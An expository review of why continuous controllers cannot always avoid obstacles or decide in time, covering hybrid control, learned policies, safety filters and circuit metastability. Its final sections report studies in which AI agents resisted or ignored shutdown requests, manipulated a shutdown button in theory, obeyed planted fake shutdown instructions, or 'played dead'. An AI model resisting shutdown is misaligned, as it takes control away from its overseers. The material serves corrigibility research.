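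The robot's behaviour also depends on its history. An arm at x = 0.05 may go to either target, so an engineer trying to reproduce a fault has to know the mode as well as the position. A restart that resets the bit can send the arm to the other target. The controllers of Sanfelice, Berkane and their colleagues work from every combination of position and mode, so a single wrong bit causes at most a detour. A fault that keeps flipping the bit could still hold the robot in place.

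Switching makes the actuator command jump. If each V is half the squared distance from its target, an arm that switches at x = 0.172 instantly changes its velocity from −1.17 to 0.83, which a real motor can't do. The 2023 paper *Hybrid Feedback for Affine Nonlinear Systems with Application to Global Obstacle Avoidance* replaces the bit with a switching variable that can also change continuously between jumps. Its smoothing mechanism removes the jump from the command while keeping the convergence guarantee.

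Finally, the designer has to fix the tolerance for errors in advance, and a larger tolerance makes the robot stick with a bad choice for longer. With μ = 2, the arm may pass up the nearer target for one that is up to 41% farther away. With μ = 4, the thresholds can be farther apart, but the arm may travel up to twice as far as necessary. With synergistic functions, δ also has to stay below the synergy gap, so a designer who needs more tolerance than the gap allows has to find a different family of functions.

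## What do these limits mean for smooth learned policies?

The point robot can always stop, so when a continuous policy fails, the robot just stands behind the pillar. A vehicle that has to keep moving doesn't have that option. If a continuous policy steers it left around an obstacle from some starting points and right from others, it will hit the obstacle from at least one starting point in between.

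Suppose a vehicle moves forward at speed 1 while its policy chooses a sideways speed u between −1 and 1. An obstacle lies 2 units ahead and covers the sideways positions y from −0.5 to 0.5, with left positive. Y is the vehicle's sideways position when it draws level with the front of the obstacle. Under a locally Lipschitz policy, Y varies continuously with the starting position. If the vehicle passes to the left of the obstacle from one start (Y > 0.5) and to the right from another (Y < −0.5), then by the intermediate value theorem Y is 0 for some start between them, and from there the vehicle hits the middle of the obstacle. The same holds for a recurrent network whose memory always starts at the same value, because Y still varies continuously with the starting position.

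### How many starts lead to a crash?

Suppose u = Ly, cut off at −1 and 1, so that the vehicle steers away from the centre line. Near the line, y grows like e^(Lt), and once it reaches 1/L, the vehicle moves sideways at full speed. To clear the obstacle, it has to get to 0.5 within 2 time units. If L is at least 2, the stretch from 1/L to 0.5 takes 0.5 − 1/L, so the vehicle must reach 1/L by time 1.5 + 1/L. It therefore crashes if it starts closer to the centre line than

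(1/L) · e^(−1.5L − 1)

For L = 1, the vehicle doesn't get up to full sideways speed before it reaches 0.5, and the limit is 0.5e⁻².

| Steepness L | Distance from the centre line within which starts crash | Share of all starts between −1.5 and 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.068 | 1 in 22 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 1 in 160 |
| 5 | 0.00004 | 1 in 37,000 |
| 10 | 0.00000001 | 1 in 130 million |

If distances are in metres, the last band extends about 11 nanometres to either side. Further training can make the band arbitrarily narrow but can't eliminate it. Limiting the network's steepness, which engineers do to make policies less sensitive to noise, widens the band.

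Random tests will almost never find such a band, but the intermediate value theorem also gives a better test, bisection. The tester takes one start that passes left and one that passes right, then repeatedly tries the start halfway between them and keeps the half in which the side changes. For L = 10, about 27 simulated runs are enough to find a crash.

### Measurement error widens the band again

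Steepness helps much less when the policy relies on a sensor. Let y* be the starting position from which the vehicle hits the middle of the obstacle. Suppose another vehicle starts a distance d to one side of y*, but a constant sensor offset makes its starting position read as y*. As in the proof of Sanfelice and colleagues, its true path runs parallel to the measured one, so it hits the obstacle if d is less than 0.5. If offsets can be as large as e, every start within e of y* is at risk, however steep the policy is. With e = 0.05, this band is more than four million times as wide as the band for L = 10 with a perfect sensor.

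A constant offset makes a steep policy crash only if it matches the start almost exactly, so this rarely happens by chance. An error that changes with position, such as the rounding error described earlier, can do more harm because it affects a strip of starts.

Learned perception can produce errors of this kind. Murillo-González and Poveda (2022), in *Data-Assisted Vision-Based Hybrid Control for Robust Stabilization with Obstacle Avoidance*, train a neural network to estimate a vehicle's position from camera images. With enough training data, they can guarantee a bound on the error, but not that it is zero. They apply the theorem of Sanfelice and colleagues on measurement errors to the remaining error. A network also makes the same error every time it gets the same image. Where its estimate hardly changes from one position to the next, the policy's action hardly changes either, even if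 the policy responds sharply to changes in the estimate. Murillo-González and Poveda therefore use a hybrid controller with hysteresis, and test it in simulation with noisy data, failing sensors and partly covered cameras.

### Is a crash inevitable?

In *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) applied the topological argument to reinforcement learning, where a policy learns by trial and error to maximise reward. They call an abrupt change of action between neighbouring states a "policy bifurcation" and prove two theorems about when a task requires one. Both theorems concern Lipschitz policies that must bring every starting state into a goal region by a fixed time without violating a constraint.

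The infeasibility theorem applies if the set of starts contains a loop that can't shrink to a point within the safe set, while every loop in the goal region can. Then no continuous policy succeeds from every start. This is the loop argument with a deadline in place of stability. The suboptimality theorem applies if the best paths from different starts pass the obstacle on different sides and together enclose it. A continuous policy can't produce all these paths, but it may still succeed with worse ones.

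Zou and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated driving tasks. In "Bypass", a car has to get around a stationary obstacle and return to its line. In "Encounter", another vehicle approaches from the left, and the car can either accelerate to pass in front of it or brake to let it through. They compared their own algorithm, MUPO, with SAC and DSAC, two standard algorithms with continuous policies. MUPO's network outputs a Gaussian mixture, in this case two candidate actions and a weight for each. The car takes the candidate with the larger weight, so its action jumps where the weights are equal. MUPO also limits the network's Lipschitz constant to keep the candidates themselves from becoming steep.

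From random starts, MUPO and DSAC earned similar rewards, and both seemed safe. They differed when Zou and colleagues started the car in "Bypass" at sideways positions of −0.01, 0 and +0.01 metres. MUPO sent the car around one side or the other, while DSAC changed the steering gradually between these starts and violated the constraint. The researchers also drove a mobile robot at 0.3 metres per second toward a square obstacle. With a continuous policy, the robot avoided the obstacle when it started to one side but hit it from a central position. With MUPO, it avoided the obstacle from every position they tried.

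Zou and colleagues call violations by continuous policies inevitable, but their theorems don't show this for "Bypass". The starts there lie on one side of the obstacle rather than encircling it, so only the suboptimality theorem applies. Their paper illustrates a continuous policy that succeeds by always passing on the same side. For the vehicle that can't stop, the constant policy u = 1 does this. The vehicle moves 2 to the left by the time it reaches the obstacle, which is enough to clear it from every start between −1.5 and 1.5. The disadvantage is that a vehicle starting at −1.5 takes a detour when it could have driven straight on.

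MUPO can favour a policy that crashes because it subtracts a penalty from the reward for each violation and then maximises the average. If starts are spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5, a policy with L = 10 crashes from so few of them that always passing left has a higher average return only if the penalty exceeds about 130 million times the average reward lost to the detour. A designer who needs safety from every start therefore can't rely on maximising the average return.

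A crash does become inevitable if the starts are spread more widely. From y = −2, full steering to the left only brings the vehicle to y = 0 at the obstacle, so it has to pass on the right. From y = 2, it has to pass on the left for the same reason. Every continuous policy then crashes from some start in between. The starts form a straight segment, but the limit on sideways speed has the same effect as a loop of starts around the obstacle. Similarly, always braking in "Encounter" is a continuous policy, and it is safe if every start leaves room to brake. But if some starts are too close to brake and others too far back to pass in front, every continuous policy causes a collision from some start between them.

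### Adding hysteresis to a trained policy

MUPO has no memory, so small measurement errors can still hold a vehicle near the line where its action jumps. In *Hysteresis-Based RL*, de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022) had already demonstrated this problem for the same non-stopping vehicle. They trained it with DQN, which estimates the value of each available action and takes the best one. The vehicle could choose among five sideways speeds from −1 to 1, and it learned to steer left when y was positive and right when y was negative. With noise of magnitude 0.1 in the measurement of y, it passed the obstacle when it started at y = 0.15 or y = −0.15 but crashed when it started at y = 0.

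They found a similar failure with PPO, a popular algorithm for continuous actions. The task was to bring a point on a circle to a target position. With noise of the same magnitude, the point reached the target from two starting positions, but when it started directly opposite the target, it was still close to where it began after 4 seconds. These are single simulated runs, so we can't tell from them how often such noise causes a failure.

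De Priester and colleagues repair such a policy by giving it a discrete memory:

1. Find the states where the trained policy's paths divide, and split the state space there.
2. Extend each part across the dividing line by running the policy for that part backward in time for a short period.
3. Retrain one policy on each extended part, starting from the original one.
4. Keep using the same policy until the system leaves its part, and then switch to the other.

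On the circle, the extended parts overlap between about 157° and 203° from the target. In that range, the point keeps moving in its current direction. Training also becomes easier, because neither network has to learn an abrupt change of direction. In simulations with the same noise as before, the point reached the target and the vehicle passed the obstacle from every start tested.

They require the overlap to be wider than the largest expected measurement error, but it has to be more than twice that error to handle the worst case. Otherwise, errors that alternate in direction can make the system switch back and forth from the middle of the overlap, as with the robot arm that chooses between two targets. On the circle, the overlap is 0.82 radians, well over twice the error of 0.1. For the obstacle, their simulations show only that the overlap is at least 0.11, whereas errors of 0.1 require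 more than 0.2.

### Policies that can choose between actions

Robot policies often learn by imitating human demonstrations, and people may pass an obstacle on either side. A network that minimises squared error learns the average of the demonstrated actions. If half the demonstrators steer fully left from the centre line and half fully right, the average is to drive straight into the obstacle. This failure can affect many more starting positions than the topological one. If the demonstrators choose a side at random everywhere in front of the obstacle, the network drives into it from all those positions. When the demonstrations are consistent, the failures can shrink to a narrow band of positions.

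Generative policies, such as diffusion and flow models, turn random noise into an action, so the same observation can lead to different actions. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez et al., 2026) tested such policies on four simulated navigation tasks with 2, 4, 16 and 16 valid routes. The policy received one image at the start and had to output the complete path. An ordinary regression network followed the average path and never succeeded. Generative policies found nearly all the routes, but on the two tasks with 16 routes they succeeded only 37% to 52% of the time.

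Continuity also explains many of these failures, but here the action varies continuously with the noise rather than the starting position. *STEP* (2026) calculates a large but finite Lipschitz bound for the network in a trained diffusion policy. For a fixed observation, such a policy is usually a continuous map from noise to action. The noise space is connected, so if some noise values lead left and others right, some lead to a path in between. Datres and colleagues call these in-between regions bridges.

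They also bound the number of separate routes that a policy can cover. Let L now be the Lipschitz constant of the map from noise to action, and Δ the smallest distance between two groups of valid actions. The number of groups that each get a probability above τ is at most

1 + (2/τ) · (|Φ⁻¹(τ)| + 1/√(2π)) · L/Δ

where Φ⁻¹ gives the quantiles of the standard normal distribution. A smooth sampler therefore can't give much weight to many distant groups. The bound is loose, since for τ = 1% it allows 16 groups once L/Δ is about 0.03. The ratios that Datres and colleagues measured for a flow policy were much higher and still made a difference. On the tasks with 2 and 4 routes, the ratios were 7.9 and 17.7, bridges were negligible, and the policy almost always succeeded. On the tasks with 16 routes, the ratios were 2.6 and 1.7. When they interpolated between noise values for different routes, about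 half the results were invalid paths, and the policy succeeded less than half the time.

In the vehicle example, suppose the policy draws a standard normal number n on the centre line and holds u = Ln, cut off at −1 and 1, until the vehicle reaches the obstacle. The vehicle crashes if u is between −0.25 and 0.25, which has a probability of 2% for L = 10 and 0.2% for L = 100. Increasing L therefore reduces the risk only in proportion to 1/L, whereas making the policy depend more steeply on position shrinks the band of bad starts exponentially.

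A policy that samples from a finite list of actions can avoid bridges. As y increases, the probability of "left" can rise smoothly from 0 to 1 while the probability of "straight ahead" stays at zero. But the vehicle has to hold each choice for long enough. Suppose it steers fully left or fully right with equal probability in front of the obstacle, and keeps going outward once it reaches y = 0.5 or −0.5. If it samples again every 0.1 time units, a vehicle on the centre line zigzags and crashes 47% of the time. If it holds each choice for 0.5 time units, it never crashes. Many recent policies output a chunk of several future actions and carry it out before using a new observation, so the current chunk serves as a short-lived memory.

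It is less clear that successful generative policies work because they can choose between actions. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared flow policies with regression networks of the same architecture on 28 benchmarks. The flow policies did clearly better on only a few tasks, mostly ones that require high precision. In Push-T, a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. When Pan and colleagues drew many actions from a state where going left and going right were equally good, all of them went to the same side. Replacing the random draw with the average action reduced the success rate only from 97% to 95%, which would be surprising if the policy were choosing between two routes.

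The benchmarks may not require a choice. Datres and colleagues estimate that five common simulation benchmarks have between 1.0 and 1.2 groups of valid actions per state on average. For their own data from a surgical robot, which can grasp tissue in two ways, they estimate up to 2.3. On that task, the regression policy averaged the two grasps and always failed. One generative policy learned only one of the grasps and still succeeded 85% of the time, much as a car in "Bypass" can always pass on the left.

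Given these results, generative policies are poor evidence that learning has overcome the topological limits. If a policy's samples on Push-T all go to one side at the symmetry axis, the policy may still change sides somewhere else. Pan and colleagues note that a flow policy is a deterministic function of the observation when the noise value is fixed. If that function is continuous and the vehicle keeps the same noise value all the way to the obstacle, the intermediate value theorem applies again, so there is still a bad start, and changing the noise value only moves it.

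### Does learning inside a safety filter avoid the problem?

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a theorem that seems to support the opposite conclusion. It concerns a perfect filter, which works on the largest set of states in which the system can stay safe forever. The filter allows every action that keeps the system in this set and replaces every other action with a safe one. If a policy trained with this filter earns a return within ε of the best possible in the filtered environment, then the policy and filter together come within ε of the best return of any safe policy, from every state in the set, so the performance lost to filtering goes to zero as ε does.

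This result is consistent with the topological theorems because it doesn't assume continuity. Oh and colleagues work in discrete time and require the policy and the filter only to be measurable, a weak condition that allows jumps. The perfect filter for the non-stopping vehicle jumps. When the vehicle is a distance d < 0.5 from the obstacle, it needs to be at least 0.5 − d from the centre line to get past. The states where a crash is unavoidable therefore form a triangle in front of the obstacle, with its tip on the centre line at distance 0.5. At the tip, only u = 1 and u = −1 are safe. The filter leaves these two actions unchanged and replaces all others with one of them, so its output must jump somewhere as the proposed action increases from −1 to 1.

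The policy itself can remain continuous. Even a network that always outputs u = 0 becomes safe with this filter, which lets the vehicle drive up to the triangle and then steers it along one of the sides. But intervening this late leaves no room for measurement error. If the filter starts to steer left at the tip and a wrong reading then briefly makes it steer right, the vehicle enters the triangle and crashes. A practical filter needs a margin, and near the tip it also needs to store which side it chose.

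If the policy and the filter are both continuous, the theorem can't guarantee a near-optimal return. Its guarantee covers every safe start, including the one from which the point robot gets stuck behind its pillar. From that start, the robot never reaches its goal, so its return falls short of the best possible by a fixed amount.

Oh and colleagues also trained a simulated car to reach a goal in a square room with four pillars. One of their filters simulates the proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and allows the action only if the car then reaches a known safe state, such as a stop. With this filter, the car had no collisions in five training runs, and its final return was as high as without a filter. A filter that relied on a learned estimate of safety allowed some collisions, but fewer than occurred without a filter. The pillars make holes in the space where the car can drive,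 so a continuous controller without memory would fail from some starts. An average over random starts would miss these failures if the starts that lead to them have zero volume, so the experiment doesn't show whether the trained cars had any.

### Discrete steps, discrete actions and text

Learned policies usually act at fixed intervals and hold each action until the next one. As noted earlier, this sampling alone doesn't remove the obstruction.

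*Learning Maximal Lyapunov Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Controllers* (Tariq, Barreau and Akhtar, 2026) proves a discrete-time version of the limit for rotating bodies. The result covers continuous policies that turn the body by less than half a turn at each step, output zero at the target orientation, and make nearby orientations converge to it exponentially. Any such policy must also output zero at some other orientation, so the body never reaches the target from there.

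Their proof depends on the steps being short:

1. Suppose the target is the only fixed orientation. Shrink all the steps continuously to zero. The map from each orientation to the next then deforms into the map that leaves every orientation unchanged.
2. The Lefschetz number, a signed count of a map's fixed points, doesn't change during this deformation. For the map that changes nothing, it equals the Euler characteristic, which is 0 for the space of orientations.
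3. The target alone would contribute +1 or −1, which is a contradiction.

A trained network rarely outputs exactly zero at the target, so Tariq and colleagues subtract the small remaining output and then estimate the set of orientations from which the policy reaches the target. They prove that, for rotating bodies, this set can never include all orientations.

The obstruction can disappear if the steps are large enough. Suppose a controller can turn a wheel through any angle in a single step. It can then bring the wheel to the target from any position in one step, so the map from current position to next position is constant, and therefore continuous. From half a turn away, turning clockwise or counter-clockwise leads to the same position, so the sequence of positions doesn't show which way the wheel turned. Large steps can also make a simulator miss a crash. If it checks for collisions only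 at the end of each step, a simulated vehicle can pass through an obstacle thinner than the distance it travels in one step, although a real vehicle would hit it.

If the set of actions is finite, as with DQN, the policy either takes the same action throughout a connected region of states or jumps between actions. The continuity theorems don't rule out a policy that jumps, but such a policy is still sensitive to measurement errors, as the crash from y = 0 shows.

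Text is further from the assumptions of these theorems. A language model reads a sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, and no continuous path leads from one sequence to another. Every function of such sequences is trivially continuous, so continuity restricts nothing. Models represent tokens as vectors in a continuous space, but actual prompts occupy only isolated points of it. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) assumes a connected space of prompts and proves that no continuous filter that rewrites prompts while preserving the model's usefulness can make every output strictly safe. It also proves parallel results for discrete prompts without using topology.

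## Can a continuous controller always choose to shut down in time?

The vehicle that hit its obstacle in the previous section couldn't stop. Most machines can, so a designer might try to prevent such crashes by having the controller shut down whenever the right action is unclear. Whether this works depends on what the controller has to do. If it only has to obey a clear command, the topological limits cause few problems. If it has to judge from its sensors whether to stop, no continuous mechanism can guarantee a decision by a given deadline. If it has a reason to resist shutdown, the problem is its goals, which the topological theorems don't cover.

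### Obeying a clear command

If the controller receives the shutdown command as a clear yes or no, such as from an operator's button, the designer can use one continuous control law for normal operation and another for stopping. The action jumps when the command arrives, but this doesn't violate continuity because there are no commands between "no" and "yes".

The designer needs a safe state to stop in and a safe manoeuvre that leads there. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three filters that rely on such a manoeuvre. A backup policy is a locally Lipschitz feedback law that brings the system into a terminal set, a set of safe states that the system never leaves under this law. The recoverable set contains all states from which the backup policy reaches the terminal set within a given time without leaving the safe set. If the shutdown command may come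 at any moment, the normal controller must always keep the system in the recoverable set. For example, a robot that moves at 2 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop, so it must never drive that fast toward a wall less than 2 metres away.

Once a wheeled robot has stopped, it can stay where it is. In *SAFTER* (2026), the terminal set for a robot with a laser scanner requires slightly more than the normal clearance from every point the scanner detects. A command of zero keeps the robot in this set as long as the obstacles stay where the scanner detected them.

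The robot must be free to stop anywhere, though. If it has to return to a charging station, the pillar causes a problem again. When a ring of robots around the pillar follows a continuous backup policy, the ring still surrounds the pillar once every robot has reached the terminal set, so the terminal set must surround the pillar too. If the robot also has to park with a given heading, continuous feedback fails even without a pillar.

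*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a safety filter on a modified F-16 fighter jet. The filter blends the pilot's commands with a backup manoeuvre that returns the aircraft to a normal condition such as level flight. The manoeuvre gets more weight as the aircraft approaches the edge of the region from which it can recover. In fourteen test scenarios over five flights, the filter enforced limits on altitude, area and acceleration, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. But an aircraft can't stop in the air, and if it flies straight and level it eventually reaches the edge of its permitted area, so it has to circle to stay inside. Because the aircraft is always moving, a continuous law can keep it in a bounded set of states only if that set has Euler characteristic 0, as the set of states around a circular holding pattern does.

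A walking robot falls over if its motors freeze mid-stride. Its body behaves roughly like a mass 1 metre above the ground that topples away from the supporting foot according to d²x/dt² = 9.8x, where x is the horizontal distance from the foot in metres. A body moving toward the foot at speed v comes to rest above it only if it starts at a distance of v/√9.8. To stop from 1 metre per second, the robot therefore has to take another step, placing its foot 32 centimetres ahead of its body, and it still has to balance afterwards.

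In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) study AI systems that receive a single yes-or-no instruction to shut down. One of their conditions, according to Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, is that shutting down is never harmful. A physical machine meets this condition only if it can stop safely from every state in which the instruction may arrive.

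### Why some states remain undecided

Now suppose that the controller itself has to decide whether to carry on or shut down. Its state includes everything that affects the decision, such as sensor readings and memory. If "carrying on" and "shut down" are two separate, asymptotically stable sets of states, then a continuous closed loop with unique trajectories leaves at least one state undecided:

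1. Each basin of attraction is open, which means that it contains a neighbourhood of each of its points. A trajectory that converges to the shut-down set gets well inside that set's basin in finite time, and trajectories from nearby starts are still close to it then, so they converge to the same set.
2. The two basins don't overlap, because no trajectory converges to both sets.
3. A connected space can't consist of two non-empty open sets that don't overlap. At least one state is therefore in neither basin.

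The same argument applies to any continuous path of states from one basin to the other, so every such path contains an undecided state.

For example, suppose the controller combines its evidence into a number m that changes according to dm/dt = m − m³. The controller carries on at m = 1 and shuts down at m = −1. Positive starting values lead to 1 and negative ones to −1, but 0 stays at 0. The closer m starts to 0, the longer it takes to approach 1 or −1. It takes 5.3 time units to reach 0.9 from 0.01, and 9.9 from 0.0001.

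In this example only one starting value never leads to a decision, but for any given deadline, a range of starting values leads to a decision too late. Lamport (1984), in *Buridan's Principle*, states the general law that a mechanism that has to make a discrete choice from a continuous range of inputs can't always do so within a fixed time. The name comes from a story associated with the medieval philosopher Jean Buridan, in which a donkey starves between two equal bales of hay. Suppose the bales are at positions 0 and 1, and A(x) is the donkey's position after a fixed time if it starts at x. A donkey that starts at a bale stays there, so A(0) = 0 and A(1) = 1. If A is continuous, it takes every value in between, so for a range of starting positions the donkey is still between the bales when the time is up.

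Lamport's modern example is a driver who stops at an unguarded railway crossing and crosses when it seems safe. She is on the far side when the train comes if she arrives long before it, and still on the near side if she arrives after it. Her position when the train comes varies continuously with her arrival time, so for some arrival times she is on the track. Lamport suggests she would start to cross, hesitate, and perhaps move back and forth between the brake and the accelerator. He considers the probability of such an accident very small, but says nobody knows whether that means once a year or once in an eon.

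In *On the Glitch Phenomenon*, Lamport and Palais (2017) assume only that a device behaves continuously over each finite period. This answers the common objection that a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit, must be discontinuous because it always ends up in one of two states. They accept that its final state depends discontinuously on its initial state, but the proof doesn't require continuity there. Imagine a device that announces its decision with a positive or a negative pulse. As the input approaches the dividing value, the pulse comes later and later, so over any fixed period the output approaches no pulse. The inputs form a connected set, so by continuity the outputs do too. But the outputs with a pulse before a fixed time fall into two separate groups, positive and negative, so some inputs must produce no pulse by then.

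### How long a close decision takes

An arbiter is a device that decides which of two buttons someone pressed first. If the presses are almost simultaneous, either answer is acceptable, but the device must give one within a fixed time. Branicky (1993), in *Why You Can't Build an Arbiter*, proves that this is impossible for a deterministic device whose parts are Lipschitz and don't change over time. The proof also shows how long decisions must take:

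1. As the interval between the presses varies, the answer has to change somewhere. For any δ > 0, two intervals that differ by less than δ therefore give opposite answers.
2. In these two cases, the difference between the device's states starts out no larger than a fixed multiple of δ.
3. If L is the Lipschitz constant of the device's dynamics, this difference grows at most like e^(Lt).
4. The two answers are a fixed distance apart. The device therefore needs a time of at least (1/L) ln(K/δ), where K is a constant that depends on the device.

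Since δ can be as small as we like, no fixed time is enough. Branicky also describes an idealized device that needs no more than this order of time. Its state x starts at 0 and moves at speed 1 after the first press, upward for one button and downward for the other. If the second press comes a time ε later, x has reached ε or −ε, and it then follows dx/dt = Lx. It reaches 1 or −1 after a further (1/L) ln(1/ε), so deciding between presses ε apart takes time of order ln(1/ε). If both presses come at exactly the same time, x stays at 0.

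This affects even the clear stop command. An operator can press the button at any moment, but a computer reads its inputs at clock ticks. If the signal changes just as the computer reads it, a circuit that represents 0 by 0 volts and 1 by 5 volts may produce 2.5 volts, which some parts of the computer may read as 0 and others as 1. Engineers call this intermediate state metastable. According to *Metastability and Synchronizers* (Ginosar, 2011), any flip-flop can easily enter such a state.

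### Latches, hysteresis and waiting

A latch is a circuit with two stable states, so it holds a decision once it has settled into one of them. Hysteresis, which the hybrid controllers described earlier use, also prevents small errors from reversing a decision. But neither limits how long the decision takes. The theory of hybrid controllers assumes that a bit changes instantly, and Branicky notes that some models of this kind allow a perfect arbiter. In a real computer, however, the bit is a voltage that has to pass through the values between those that represent 0 and 1.

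The Schmitt trigger is an electronic circuit with hysteresis, meaning that its output depends on its past. *The Metastable Behavior of a Schmitt-Trigger* (2020) examines whether the circuit can get stuck between its two output levels. *Does Cascading Schmitt-Trigger Stages Improve the Metastable Behavior?* (2020) explains that it can if the input goes slightly past the threshold, falls back and then stays constant. Few inputs do this, so the trigger makes the problem much rarer but doesn't eliminate it.

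The usual remedy is to wait. A synchronizer is a circuit that takes in a signal and gives it time to settle before the rest of the computer uses it. The University of Washington's *Calculating probability of failure* gives the mean time between failures as

e^(t/τ) / (T₀ · f · a)

Here t is the waiting time, f is the clock frequency, and a is the number of times per second that the input changes. T₀ and τ depend on the circuit, with typical values of 0.4 seconds and 1.5 nanoseconds. For a clock frequency of 10 megahertz and an input that changes 100 times per second, the formula gives:

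| Waiting time | Mean time between failures |
|---|---|
| 30 nanoseconds | 1.2 seconds |
| 60 nanoseconds | 19 years |
| 75 nanoseconds | 410,000 years |

Under Kinniment's (2009) rule of thumb, a synchronizer that waits 35τ fails about once a century. For this circuit, this wait is about 50 nanoseconds. But if a controller's evidence takes a second to grow by a factor of e, the wait is 35 seconds, which may be too long for a vehicle.

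The formula also assumes that the input changes at random moments. Kinniment warns that inputs can be "malicious" and cause metastability every time. Lamport mentions that a test circuit can search for the point of indecision and make an arbiter hang for milliseconds, even though it normally decides within a microsecond.

Although no digital circuit can avoid, resolve or detect metastability with certainty, a well-designed circuit can keep it from spreading. *Codes for Metastability-Containing Addition* (Bund, Lenzen and Medina, 2026) discusses circuits in which an undecided bit affects the output only if the other bits don't determine it. If a machine has to stop when either of two sensors signals a stop, such a circuit responds to one clear stop signal even if the other signal is still undecided.

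### Stopping by default

Lamport argues that telling the controller to stop if it hasn't decided in time only moves the decision back a level, because the controller then has to decide whether it has decided. Branicky makes the same point about devices with a third output that means "I don't know", because three separate outputs still form a disconnected set.

Stopping does help if every intermediate outcome is also safe. Lamport describes a driver who has to pass to the left or right of a tree in the middle of the road. If he keeps his speed, he hits the tree from some starting positions, like the vehicle that can't stop. But he can slow down more the closer his course would take him to the tree, and stop in front of it if he is heading straight for it. His speed then varies continuously with his course, and he never hits the tree, although he may sit in front of it for a long time. The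 driver at the railway crossing can't use this method, because the positions between the two sides are on the track.

Kim and colleagues describe a practical rule of this kind, called model predictive shielding. Like the filter in the previous section that simulates a fallback manoeuvre, it stops the machine unless a check passes. The machine follows the normal controller for one more interval only if the backup policy could still bring it safely into the terminal set afterwards.

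If the machine starts in the recoverable set and the simulation is accurate, it always has a safe way to stop, because the check allows an interval only if it has found a safe way to stop from the state where the interval ends. The machine can follow the backup policy whenever a check's result is late, so the slow judgement about the evidence no longer has a deadline. The hardware still has to register whether the result has arrived, which is an arbiter problem, but a synchronizer can do this reliably within nanoseconds.

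The rule makes the machine more cautious than necessary. Suppose a robot moves at 2 metres per second, can accelerate at 1 metre per second squared in any direction, and runs the check every 0.1 seconds. To get past a post straight ahead, it has to move 0.3 metres sideways. This takes 0.77 seconds, so the robot can safely drive straight until it is 1.55 metres from the post. But it needs 2 metres to brake and covers another 0.2 metres before the next check, so the rule makes it brake if it is still driving straight at 2.2 metres. Kim and colleagues attribute this caution to the rule testing whether the backup manoeuvre is safe, not whether the normal controller is. An alternative, gatekeeper, looks for the longest time that the robot can follow the normal controller before switching to the backup policy. It can therefore accept a plan that swerves past the post first and brakes afterwards,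 if the plan fits within its time horizon.

If the controller relies on noisy evidence, a stricter rule for continuing also causes more needless stops. Suppose it computes a normally distributed score with standard deviation 0.5 and a mean of 1 when continuing is safe and −1 when it isn't. If it continues whenever the score is above 0, it makes the wrong choice 2.3% of the time, whether or not continuing is safe. If it requires a score above 0.5, it wrongly continues only 0.13% of the time but stops needlessly 16% of the time. Needless stops may do little harm in a warehouse robot, but they are harmful in a machine that people rely on to keep running.

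### When an agent has a reason to resist

An AI agent may not stop even when it has a clear command and a safe way to do so. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that an AI, unlike an ordinary machine, can model its own stop mechanism and act to defeat it. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues asked how to design agents that tolerate or assist attempts to correct them or turn them off. Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) narrows the question to designing agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, don't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently.

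Thornley proves that agents satisfying some seemingly harmless conditions often violate the second requirement. Suppose an agent values continuing at 10 and being shut down at 4. If it leaves the button alone, someone presses it with probability 0.5, and the expected value is 7. If it can reduce this probability to 0.1, the expected value rises to 9.4, so it interferes. If the values are swapped, the agent gains by having the button pressed. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) reaches a related result for agents that maximise a single reward. If they can tamper with the reward or shut down, no reward meets all the criteria of Soares and colleagues in every such setting.

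In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that such arguments show it would be hard to shut down an agent about to cause a catastrophe. Thornley assumes that the agent cares only about what happens as a result of manipulating the button, not about the manipulation itself, and Thorstad notes that some natural responses deny this assumption. He also argues that the experimental evidence is limited. In one experiment, three of thirteen models resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time while working through a list of mathematics problems, but clearer instructions greatly reduced the resistance.

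*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded sessions of AI agents working on computer tasks. The agents could verify a request by checking its signature. Across seven models, they failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4% in recorded conversations with developers. In the developer conversations, 61% of the failures came after the agent had verified the request. Some agents explained that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. Without the signature check, agents also stopped when they shouldn't have. One model obeyed 26 of 32 fake requests planted in files and query results.

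The topological theorems don't explain these failures, because they describe how a closed loop moves, not why its designer or its training made it move that way. An agent that never shuts down has no undecided states, so it is consistent with the two-basin argument. Conversely, an agent with no wish to continue can still take too long to decide.

No published work seems to apply Brockett's condition or Buridan's principle to the shutdown of AI agents, so applying them this way is an inference from results about circuits and control systems. The inference is most plausible for an agent that judges continuous evidence, such as sensor readings. If the probability that the agent has shut down by a given time varies continuously with the evidence, and is near 0 in some cases and near 1 in others, then it is one half for some evidence in between. For a single program, either outcome may be acceptable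 in that case. But if an agent consists of several programs that judge the evidence separately, some may stop while others carry on. Carey and Everitt count a system as shut down only if all its subagents have shut down.

Gunter and colleagues come closest to this question by asking whether an agent that doesn't resist shutdown in one setting still doesn't resist in a slightly different one. They prove that, for agents that nearly maximise a known reward, a small enough change adds at most about one step to the expected time until shutdown, provided that the agent doesn't "play dead". Playing dead means entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that the agent can leave. An arbitrarily small change to the setting can create such a state, and the agent may then never shut down.
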